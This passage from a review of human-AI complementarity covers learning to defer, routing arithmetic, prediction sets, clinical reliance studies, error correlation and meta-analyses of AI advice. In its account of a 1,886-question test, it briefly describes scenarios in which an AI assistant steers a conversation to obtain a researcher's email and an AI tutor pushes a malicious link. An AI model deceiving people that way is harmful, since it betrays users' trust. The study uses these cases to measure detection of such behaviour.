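In practice nobody knows *a*(*x*) or *h*(*x*), and Mozannar and Sontag note that a computer cannot efficiently minimise the system's error count directly. They replace it with a smoother quantity that has the same best solution. The AI, an ordinary classifier, gets one extra output, "ask the person", alongside its possible answers, and it divides a total score of 1 among all of these outputs. For each training case the loss is

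−log(score of the correct answer) − log(score of "ask")

where the second term counts only if the person got that case right. Training therefore pushes up the correct answer every time, and pushes up "ask" on the kinds of case where the person does well. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's score settles at its probability of being correct divided by 1 + *h*(*x*), and the score for "ask" settles at *h*(*x*) divided by the same number. Picking the highest score is then the same as following the rule with a free consultation.

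Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets a limited model specialize in the cases it will handle itself. In 200 simulated problems with models limited to straight boundaries between cases, joint training beat a method that compares separately trained confidence estimates by an average of 6.4 percentage points. On a standard set of small photographs, with only 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, joint training scored 70.1% and the separate method 62.3%.

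A test with real human labels produced a smaller gain. Mozannar and Sontag used photographs that had each been labelled by about fifty crowdworkers, and simulated an average worker by drawing from those labels. This worker was right 95.2% of the time. The best deferring system scored 96.3%, and it answered about half the images itself with 99.2% accuracy. The system that compared separate confidence estimates scored 95.1%, no better than giving every image to the worker.

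### How much routing can gain

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases, of which 700 are routine and 300 are unusual. An AI gets 95% of the routine cases and 60% of the unusual ones right. A person gets 85% of the routine cases and 80% of the unusual ones right.

AI alone: 700 × 0.95 + 300 × 0.60 = 665 + 180 = 845

Human alone: 700 × 0.85 + 300 × 0.80 = 595 + 240 = 835

Perfect routing: 700 × 0.95 + 300 × 0.80 = 665 + 240 = 905

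The AI alone is 84.5% accurate and the person alone is 83.5% accurate, but giving the routine cases to the AI and the unusual ones to the person raises accuracy to 90.5%. The team is complementary even though neither member has become more accurate on either kind of case. The team gets 60 more answers right than the AI alone, all on the unusual cases, where the person is 20 points more accurate than the AI.

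A real router will sometimes mistake one kind of case for the other. On average, each unusual case left with the AI reduces the number of correct answers by 0.20, and each routine case sent to the person reduces it by 0.10. If the router misjudges the same share *e* of both kinds, the team gets 905 − 130*e* cases right. The last column of the table also accounts for the person's time, counting each case the person handles as one twentieth of an error.

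| Cases misrouted | Cases sent to the person | Correct answers | Gain over AI alone | Gain after paying for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 905 | +60 | +45 |
| 10% | 340 | 892 | +47 | +30 |
| 20% | 380 | 879 | +34 | +15 |
| 30% | 420 | 866 | +21 | 0 |
| 50% | 500 | 840 | −5 | −30 |

A router that is right four times in five loses nearly half of the possible gain. It also sends the person more work than a perfect router would, because routine cases outnumber unusual ones and so more of them are misrouted. Once the clinic pays for that work, misrouting 30% of cases eliminates the benefit. A random router does slightly worse than having no person at all.

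"Perfect" here means only that the router always recognises the kind of case. A router that knew which of the two would be right on each case would do much better. If their mistakes were independent within each kind, at least one of them would be right on about 971 of the 1,000 cases, which is the most any router could get right. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that no method that always selects one member's answer can outperform choosing the better answer on each case, since when both are wrong there is nothing correct to select. Ferrario suggests that high-stakes work may call for this stricter benchmark. Routing can still satisfy the ordinary definition of complementarity, as it does in the clinic, but beating that benchmark would require combining the two judgments into a new answer.

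### What the router has to know about people

The AI can estimate its own accuracy from any set of cases with known answers. To estimate the person's accuracy, it also needs that person's answers, and experts' time is expensive. In the crowdworker test, Mozannar and Sontag used human answers for only 5,000 images. They trained a model on these to predict when the worker would be wrong, then used its predictions in place of the missing human answers for 50,000 other images. The router uses only whether the person would be wrong, not which wrong answer they would give, which makes the prediction easier.

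Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's decisions, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. This may work for a typical colleague but fail for someone who differs from the average. If the doctor on duty in the example gets only 55% of the unusual cases right, a router built for the average doctor leads to 830 correct decisions, 15 fewer than the AI would make alone.

Much of the recent technical work is about choosing among several people. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also identifies a weakness in earlier training methods, including Mozannar and Sontag's. Minimising the older losses may not find an error-free division of the cases, even when the available models include one. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) looks for an alternative to treating deferral as an extra answer. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying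 Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary while the system is still learning, as in a department where staff come and go. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds advice that depends on which expert receives the case, so routing and advising are becoming harder to separate.

People also have limited time. If the doctor can take only 150 of the 300 unusual cases, the best possible score falls from 905 to 875. With a cap, it is sensible to rank cases by how much the person would add, *h*(*x*) − *a*(*x*), and send the person those at the top. This is equivalent to raising the minimum gain required to send a case until the number sent fits the cap. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025) addresses both workload and missing human answers. A daily cap is simpler than a real clinic, where ten difficult cases may arrive in the same hour and somebody has to decide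 whether they can wait.

The most problematic assumption is that people will stay as accurate once routing begins. The doctor was 80% accurate on unusual cases while also seeing routine ones. Without the routine cases, doctors get less practice at recognising what normal looks like and have no easy cases to give them a break. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators, arguing that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. If the doctor's accuracy on unusual cases fell to 70%, half of the gain would disappear, and at 60% all of it would. Accuracy could also rise, because the doctor would have more time for each case.

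These experiments cannot settle the matter, because nobody in them had to work through a stream of deferred cases. The crowdworkers labelled their photographs without any router, and Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data. A clinic would have to keep measuring its doctors' performance after the change. It could do that by sending them a random sample of routine cases, which would also keep them in practice but would cause about one extra error for every ten cases sent.

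Routing can also make a system less fair than either the AI or the person alone. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had an AI and a simulated person decide whether tweets were offensive, and measured how much more often each wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the AI and 0.03 for the person, but when a router chose between them by comparing their confidence, the system's gap was 0.449. With a different simulated person, whose own gap was larger at 0.084, the system's gap fell to 0.151. An evaluator who checked the AI and the person separately would not have foreseen either result, so evaluators have to test the routed system as a whole.

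### Narrowing the options instead

Routing gives some cases entirely to the person and the rest to the AI, whereas a *prediction set* involves the person in every case but limits their options. If there are ten possible diagnoses, the AI might rule out seven and leave the doctor to choose among the other three. This is level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer narrows the options to a few. Straitouri and colleagues studied how people and AI could achieve complementarity using sets built with conformal prediction, a statistical method.

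The method needs a batch of past cases with known answers. The designer records the probability the AI gave to the correct answer in each case, then finds a cut-off that, say, 95% of those probabilities clear. On a new case, the set contains every answer whose probability clears that cut-off. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, the set will contain the correct answer about 95% of the time. The set is longer when the AI spreads its probability over more answers, so the AI leaves more to the person on the cases where it is less certain.

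The designer has to decide how often the set should contain the correct answer, and raising that rate can make the team less accurate. Suppose a doctor picks the right diagnosis from all ten options 70% of the time, and an AI's first choice is right 72% of the time. Sets of about three options contain the right diagnosis in 95% of cases, and the doctor then picks it 85% of the time, for an overall accuracy of about 81%. Longer sets contain it in 99% of cases but also include more wrong options. If the doctor then picks it only 75% of the time, overall accuracy falls to about 74%.

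A strict prediction set prevents the doctor from choosing an answer that the AI has wrongly excluded, even if the doctor is certain of it. It also saves less labour than routing, because the doctor still sees every case, but the doctor keeps practising on the whole range of cases, which avoids some of the problems Bainbridge described. Prediction sets can also be used to select which human experts should look at a case, as in a 2025 method by Paat and Shen that Ferrario describes.

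De Toni and colleagues showed that finding the best possible sets is computationally infeasible in general. Campagner and colleagues present this result as a limit on deferral as a whole. Such results concern the worst case, meaning that no known method can quickly find the best division of work for every problem. A designer can still find a good division for a particular clinic and check, on new cases, that it beats both the doctor and the AI working alone.

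## When can a team be more accurate than its better member?

In many teams, the person and the AI both judge every case, and the person settles any disagreement. A table of 100 invented X-rays shows exactly when such a team is more accurate than its better member. Suppose an AI reads 80 of them correctly and a doctor reads 70.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
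| AI wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Assume that any answer they agree on stands. The 60 shared successes then stay right and the 10 shared failures stay wrong, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer. That leaves 30 disagreements. Let *a* be the share of the AI's 20 unique successes that the doctor accepts, and *h* the share of her own 10 unique successes that she keeps. The team's score is

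T = 60 + 20*a* + 10*h*

Even a doctor who settles every disagreement correctly only gets the team to 90. To beat the AI, the team needs 60 + 20*a* + 10*h* > 80, which rearranges to

10*h* > 20(1 − *a*)

The left side is the number of AI errors the doctor corrects, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers she replaces with wrong ones. If she accepts the AI's answer in half of the cases that only the AI gets right, and keeps her own answer in 90% of the cases that only she gets right, she corrects 9 errors and replaces 10 correct answers with wrong ones. The team then scores 79, which is 9 more than she scores alone and 1 less than the AI.

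Dividing both sides gives *h* / (1 − *a*) > 2. For the team to be more accurate than the AI alone, the doctor must be more than twice as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right, counting only cases where they disagree. A doctor who cannot tell whether the AI is right overrules it equally often in both situations, so her team never beats the AI, and the best she can do is always defer to it.

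Now suppose a better AI reads 90 of the X-rays correctly. Both are right on 65, only the AI on 25, only the doctor on 5, and neither on 5. The score becomes 65 + 25*a* + 5*h*, with a ceiling of 95, and the team beats the AI only if

5*h* > 25(1 − *a*)

For the team to beat the stronger AI, the doctor must accept the AI's answer in more than 80% of the cases that only the AI gets right, even if she corrects every error she can. Suppose she accepts it in 80% of those cases and keeps her own answer in 80% of the cases that only she gets right. With the weaker AI, her team scores 84, four more than the AI alone. With the stronger AI, it scores 89, one fewer than the AI alone, although she is just as good at spotting the stronger AI's errors as the weaker one's.

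### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues describe each case with a three-digit *reliance pattern*, which records whether the unaided person, the AI and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In a 101 case, the person correctly overruled the AI, and in a 010 case, the person rejected good advice. They prove that, if the team keeps every answer on which the person and the AI agree, a team with a more accurate AI is complementary exactly when 101 cases outnumber 010 cases. This is the same condition as in the X-ray example. If the person is more accurate, the cases where the AI's advice corrected the person's error (011) must instead outnumber those where it led the person to abandon a right answer (100).

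The seven clinical studies they analysed contain enough detail to calculate *a* and *h*. All figures below are percentages.

| Study | Human alone | AI alone | Team | AI's unique successes accepted (*a*) | Human's unique successes kept (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 16 | 91 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 86 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 | 85 |
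| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 85 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 78 |
| Colonoscopy, lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 64 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 81 | 90 |

The clinicians were more accurate than the AI in the last three teams, which were complementary, and less accurate than the AI in the four that were not. Campagner and colleagues interpret this as a "dominance trap", in which people become less willing to correct a strong AI.

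The counts don't fit that explanation well. In the four failures, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their own unique successes but accepted only 16% to 41% of the AI's, so the problem was under-reliance. In the inflammation study, for example, they overruled the AI correctly 336 times and wrongly 350 times. A stronger AI does make complementarity harder, but the X-ray arithmetic is enough to explain why, since a stronger AI leaves clinicians fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly overrule. The strength of the AI may not be what separated the successes from the failures, because all four failures used a simulated AI, while two of the three successes used a real one.

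Clinicians also sometimes change an answer that they and the AI agreed on. In the spinal study, they corrected 10 of the 14 readings that both had got wrong, and abandoned 16 of the 177 that both had got right. In the colitis study, the team got 70 more answers right than the clinicians alone, out of 4,336, and more than half of that gain came from cases where the person and the AI had agreed at first. Perhaps some clinicians took a second look because the study asked them for a final decision. Campagner and colleagues therefore prove a more general condition, that the net gain from settling disagreements must exceed any net loss from changing agreed answers. Ferrario and colleagues add that if a question has more than two possible answers, a team can settle on one that neither member proposed.

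### How far the mistakes overlap

The ceiling depends on how often both members are wrong about the same case. Researchers often measure this with *error correlation*, the correlation between the person being wrong and the AI being wrong, which is zero if the errors are independent. In the table, the AI always has 80 correct answers and the doctor 70, and only the number of cases both get wrong changes.

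| Both wrong | Error correlation | Only the doctor right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | 20 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 14 | 94 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0 | 80 |

In the last row, the doctor misses every case that the AI misses, so she can't correct any of them. The team therefore can't be complementary, however it settles disagreements.

However, a low error correlation does not guarantee much room for improvement. With the 90%-accurate AI, the correlation is lower than with the 80%-accurate one (about 0.15 versus 0.22), but the possible gain is half as large. An evaluator needs all four numbers in the table of agreements and disagreements.

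### What the theorems rule out

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study teams that use a formula to combine a person's judgment with an AI's. They prove that complementarity, meaning that the team has a lower error than either member alone, is impossible under some conditions, and they give examples where it is achievable. In their model, the team's expected error on each kind of case is a weighted average of the person's and the AI's. If the weights are the same for every kind of case, the team's overall error is the same weighted average of the two overall errors, so it cannot be lower than both.

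In the clinic from the routing example, the AI is better at routine cases and the person is better at unusual ones. On the clinic's 1,000 cases, the AI alone makes 155 errors and the person alone makes 165. If the team weights both members equally on every case, it makes 160 errors. If it instead puts 80% of the weight on whichever member is better at each kind of case, it makes 121. If the AI were better at both kinds of case, no choice of weights would make the team more accurate than the AI alone. The model leaves out any discussion that leads to a better answer than either member started with.

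Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that a team cannot, in general, use its members' confidence to guarantee that combining their judgments does no harm. They consider yes-or-no questions on which each of two members gives a probability, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a decision. Both members are *calibrated*, meaning that when one of them gives a probability of 60%, the answer turns out to be yes 60% of the time. A rule can guarantee doing no worse than the *less* accurate member only if it always follows the same member, except that it may switch when the other member is completely certain.

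A team can go wrong by following whichever member is more confident. Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance of a fracture in 50 patients.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fracture | 60% | 10% | No fracture (wrong) |
| 2 | No fracture | 60% | 0% | No fracture |
| 27 | No fracture | 0% | 10% | No fracture |
| 18 | No fracture | 0% | 0% | No fracture |

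Both are calibrated. The doctor assigns a 60% probability of a fracture to five patients, three of whom have one, and the AI assigns 10% to thirty patients, three of whom have one. The doctor alone would make 2 errors, while the AI alone and the rule would each make 3. If we add another 50 patients for whom the doctor and the AI swap roles, each makes 5 errors alone over all 100 patients, but the rule makes 6, as does averaging the two probabilities.

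But someone with records of past cases would notice that whenever one member said 60% and the other said 10%, the patient had a fracture. A rule based on that pattern would get all 100 patients right. So complementarity is still possible, but the theorem shows that calibrated confidence alone cannot guarantee it. The team also needs data on how the two members' judgments relate to each other and to the truth, or a good reason to believe their errors are independent. When a team has neither, Peng and colleagues suggest that one member decide and the other step in only to fix obvious mistakes. Their proof does not cover questions with more than two answers or every way of scoring predictions. For example, if the aim is to minimise the squared error of the probabilities, a simple average never does worse than the less accurate member.

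*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical model for combining human and AI predictions. Bayesian methods treat each opinion as evidence, so the result depends on how much that evidence overlaps. Suppose fractures and healthy bones are equally common, and a doctor and an AI each put the chance of a fracture at 70%. If their evidence is independent, multiplying their odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both are reacting to the same shadow on the X-ray, the second opinion adds no information and the chance is still 70%. A good model therefore has to estimate the overlap and discount for it. Campagner and colleagues warn that such models often rely on strong assumptions, for example that certain quantities follow a normal distribution.

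Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write that in the model of Steyvers and colleagues, a low correlation between the members' errors is necessary but not sufficient for a team to be more accurate than its better member. They also claim that above a critical correlation, no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can make the team more accurate. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while the 1,847 above it gained a statistically insignificant 0.3. Gains were also larger when the person and the classifier differed more in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy.

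The pattern is believable, but the threshold is doubtful. Guo and colleagues say that the error correlation must be below 0.8 for two members who are each 80% accurate, but their formula gives 3.2. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a threshold of 3.2 rules out nothing. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only for members who are barely better than chance.

A simple example also shows that complementarity is possible even when the members' errors are highly correlated. Suppose two members are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. They disagree on about 3 cases in 100, and each is right in half of those. Anyone who can settle more than half of these disagreements correctly makes the team more accurate than either member. The gain is at most 1.6 percentage points, so high correlation makes complementarity barely worthwhile.

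### Conversation can break the ceiling

Guo and colleagues exclude conversations in which the members come up with new answers. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people got 55.5% of answers right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people gained 24 percentage points from working with GPT-4o and 16 from working with Llama, even though it was less accurate than they were. People also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

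They then applied the same method to earlier experiments in which an AI gave advice and an explanation but could not hold a conversation. Those teams achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing the better of the two answers. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

The ceiling of 90 in the X-ray example therefore applies when a team chooses between finished answers. A team may exceed that ceiling if the person can question the AI, give it a hint or correct one step of its reasoning. Both models are now old, though, and a current one would probably leave fewer unsolved questions for a person to help with.

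### A test on 1,886 questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, counted how often people and an AI were right on the same questions. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering graduate-level science, long stories, searches for facts and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and they used its most common answer from 20 attempts at each question. More than 400 people recruited online also answered, and the researchers used the majority answer to each question. They left out one source on which the AI scored 98.3%, tuned their methods on part of the remaining data and tested them on 952 questions.

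| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41.0% | 27.9% | 68.9% |
| AI wrong | 8.9% | 22.2% | 31.1% |
| Total | 49.9% | 50.1% | 100% |

Perfect choices would have scored 77.8%. The best combination scored 69.3%, only 0.4 percentage points (about four questions out of 952) above the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

One problem was that people were right and the AI wrong on only 85 questions (8.9%). The other was that the researchers used confidence to decide whose answer to take, and the AI was often confident when it was wrong, so the system took the people's answer on only 9 of those 85 questions. Even the best possible confidence threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have gained only 0.6 points.

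The deception questions left the most room for the team to improve. They made up about a fifth of the test but a third of the cases where only people were right, and the AI's confidence on them predicted whether its answer was correct no better than chance. In one set, people caught an assistant steering a conversation to get a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links disguised as educational material. A system that recognised the type of threat might choose between the human's and the AI's answers better than one that relied on confidence.

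Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's 37.7%. But the improvement was clear only on questions the AI had got right. Another method had the AI break a question into smaller ones and pass the hardest ones to people. This helped with questions that required a chain of facts, but it failed on every deception question. For one conversation, in which an AI tutor was trying to get someone to click a malicious link, the AI produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

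The small gain may not hold for other teams. The participants were not experts in the subjects, and they could use the internet and other AI tools, which may have made their mistakes more like the AI's. An earlier study of fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), had more success. Xu and colleagues report that its human-AI combination scored 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone.

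### Letting a second person break the tie

People often resist advice, so some researchers collect human and AI judgments separately and then combine them, but this does not always help. In a contest to predict how new ventures would perform, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that no combination of a human's predictions with a model's was more accurate than the best model alone. Adding a weaker forecaster to a stronger one generally made the predictions worse.

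Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a method that requires no statistical training. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case independently and breaks the tie. Both *a* and *h* depend on how often the second person is right about disputed cases. If the second person is right about 70% of them, the team with the 80%-accurate AI scores 60 + 14 + 7 = 81, one more than the AI alone. With the 90%-accurate AI, the team scores 65 + 17.5 + 3.5 = 86, four fewer than the AI alone.

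Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopies, faked videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. They simulated the teams by pairing people who had judged the same cases unaided. The tiebreak method was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It also beat advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people detected barely better than chance.

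The improvement came from how the two methods settled disagreements. In about 21% of all cases, the person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right. Advised people accepted the AI's answer in only 34% of these cases, while tiebreakers accepted it in 71%. In another 13% of all cases, the person and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong. Advised people kept their own correct answer in 80% of these cases, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer in only 47%.

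At these rates, advised people corrected roughly 10 AI errors in every 100 cases but replaced about 14 correct AI answers with wrong ones, so they got 3 or 4 fewer cases right than the AI alone. Tiebreakers corrected about 6 errors and introduced about 6, which made them about as accurate as the AI. Tiebreaking was therefore clearly better than advice but not complementary on average, though results varied between datasets.

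The 47% is worse than a coin toss. Hiding the AI's answer from people keeps them from copying it, but they can still find the same cases difficult as the AI does. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper on the same method, found that the method's success seems to depend on people and AI making uncorrelated decisions.

The method also takes more labor, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best people for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases. When a low performer had a high performer as tiebreaker, the pair was 17 percentage points more accurate than the low performer with AI advice. In the X-ray example, a senior doctor who was right on 90% of disputed cases would raise the team's score to 87 with the weaker AI and 92 with the stronger one, so each team would score higher than its AI alone.

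## What happens when AI advises and a person decides?

The broadest evidence on AI advice is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI teams on average do better than the human alone but worse than the better of the two alone. They searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

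Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality. To put them all on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a statistic called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (team's average − baseline's average) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. The correction is small, about 2% in an experiment with 50 people. Suppose people working alone get 70 of 100 cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If teams average 76.4, their *g* against the human alone is +0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team scores higher than about 74% of people working alone.

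The pooled uplift was +0.64. The pooled result was −0.23 when compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, equivalent to 2.3 fewer correct answers in the example.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against better member, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against better member, human stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
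| Team against better member, AI stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Team against better member, decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Team against better member, creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The uplift may be somewhat overstated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people. They found no signs of this bias in the results on complementarity. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so neither average is a good prediction for any particular team.

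### Who is stronger, and at what

Teams usually outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone when the person was the stronger member, but usually not when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate, and people with its advice 90%.

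Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If people and the AI made independent mistakes, and people kept every answer they shared with the AI, then the people judging hotel reviews settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, while those classifying birds settled about 86% correctly. The people judging hotel reviews would have done better by always siding with the AI, which would have settled 69% of their disagreements correctly.

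The kind of task also mattered. Teams lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options, as in a diagnosis. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, teams did slightly better than their better member. That gain was not statistically significant and came from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant, possibly because creative work often includes routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate sub-tasks in advance. Those teams averaged +0.22, but that is too few experiments to show much.

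Most of the AI systems in the meta-analysis predate current language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that newer teams would do better. But the pattern has returned with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the original analysis. The uplift was +0.53, close to the earlier figure. The teams did worse than their better member (−0.35), though the gap shrank to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments.

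AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update. In a check of 30 papers, a second AI found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, though the researchers call their checks small. A bigger limitation is that only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how the AI performed alone. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models it covers were probably out of date by the time the papers appeared.

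### Why people take bad advice and reject good advice

Over-reliance often begins when people don't check the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom think through each suggestion, because doing so takes effort. Instead, they decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. People who see the AI's answer before forming their own may also anchor on it and consider fewer alternatives.

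Under-reliance has other causes. Some people dislike automation, and some resist unsolicited advice that contradicts what they already think. Under-reliance was the main problem in the four clinical studies described earlier where the team failed to beat the AI.

People also differ in how readily they defer. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data on 1,621 people, many of whom received an AI's advice, and found that on some tasks people varied nearly as much in their willingness to follow the AI as in the quality of their own judgment. If someone defers readily, whether they look skilled or careless will depend on the AI's accuracy.

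Urging people to trust an AI less will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, and urging more trust will do the opposite. To reduce both, people must get better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers have tried to help by explaining the advice, giving feedback, making people think first, and teaching them where the AI fails.

### Explanations and feedback

Seeing an AI's reasons should help people reject its bad advice. In early experiments, people who received explained advice did better than people working alone, but the AI alone would have done better still in all eight recent studies listed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). In one study, people detected fake reviews with 51% accuracy, the team with 75% and the AI with 87%. The explanations might have helped there merely by persuading people to follow a much stronger AI.

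Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Roughly 1,600 online workers either judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. After each item, they learned whether they were right. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the AI.

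On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighting that explained the answer reached 88%. On all three tasks, the teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations never added significantly to the gain. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer persuaded people whether or not it was correct, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

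Explanations handwritten by one of the researchers did no better than the automatic ones. The researchers also tried presenting arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to follow the AI's doubtful answers, but they then had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not rise significantly.

Displaying the AI's confidence is simpler and seems to work about as well. But every AI-assisted participant in that experiment saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the display itself contributed. In the original meta-analysis, neither confidence displays nor explanations made a significant difference to complementarity. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with greater uplift, as one would expect if explanations mainly encourage people to follow an AI that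 outperforms them.

Explanations may be more useful to people who can find out whether the advice was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis to see how much the participants could have learned. Only 10 included outcome feedback, where participants saw the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Participants had little chance to discover how reliable the AI was, or how reliable they were themselves.

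When participants got explanations but no feedback, the team did worse than its better member (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, the estimate was +0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48), so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This pattern is plausible because people find it hard to discount a convincing explanation until they have seen similar ones given for wrong answers.

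But the evidence is only correlational. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and only 24 of the 370 comparisons combined feedback with explanations. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways that helped the team. For example, the workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment got feedback and formed complementary teams, but the researchers had also matched the AI's accuracy to theirs, and the workers who saw no explanations did just as well. When Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, the direction of the effect stayed the same.

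Even if feedback works, many jobs don't provide it quickly. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn little from feedback that is late or noisy, or when nothing they can see predicts whether the AI is right.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder for people to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

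These prompts to think reduced over-reliance but did not end it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people accepted its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they got a prompt. The table shows how often each group picked the right ingredient. The last row follows from the other two, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Immediate advice | Prompt to think |
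|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

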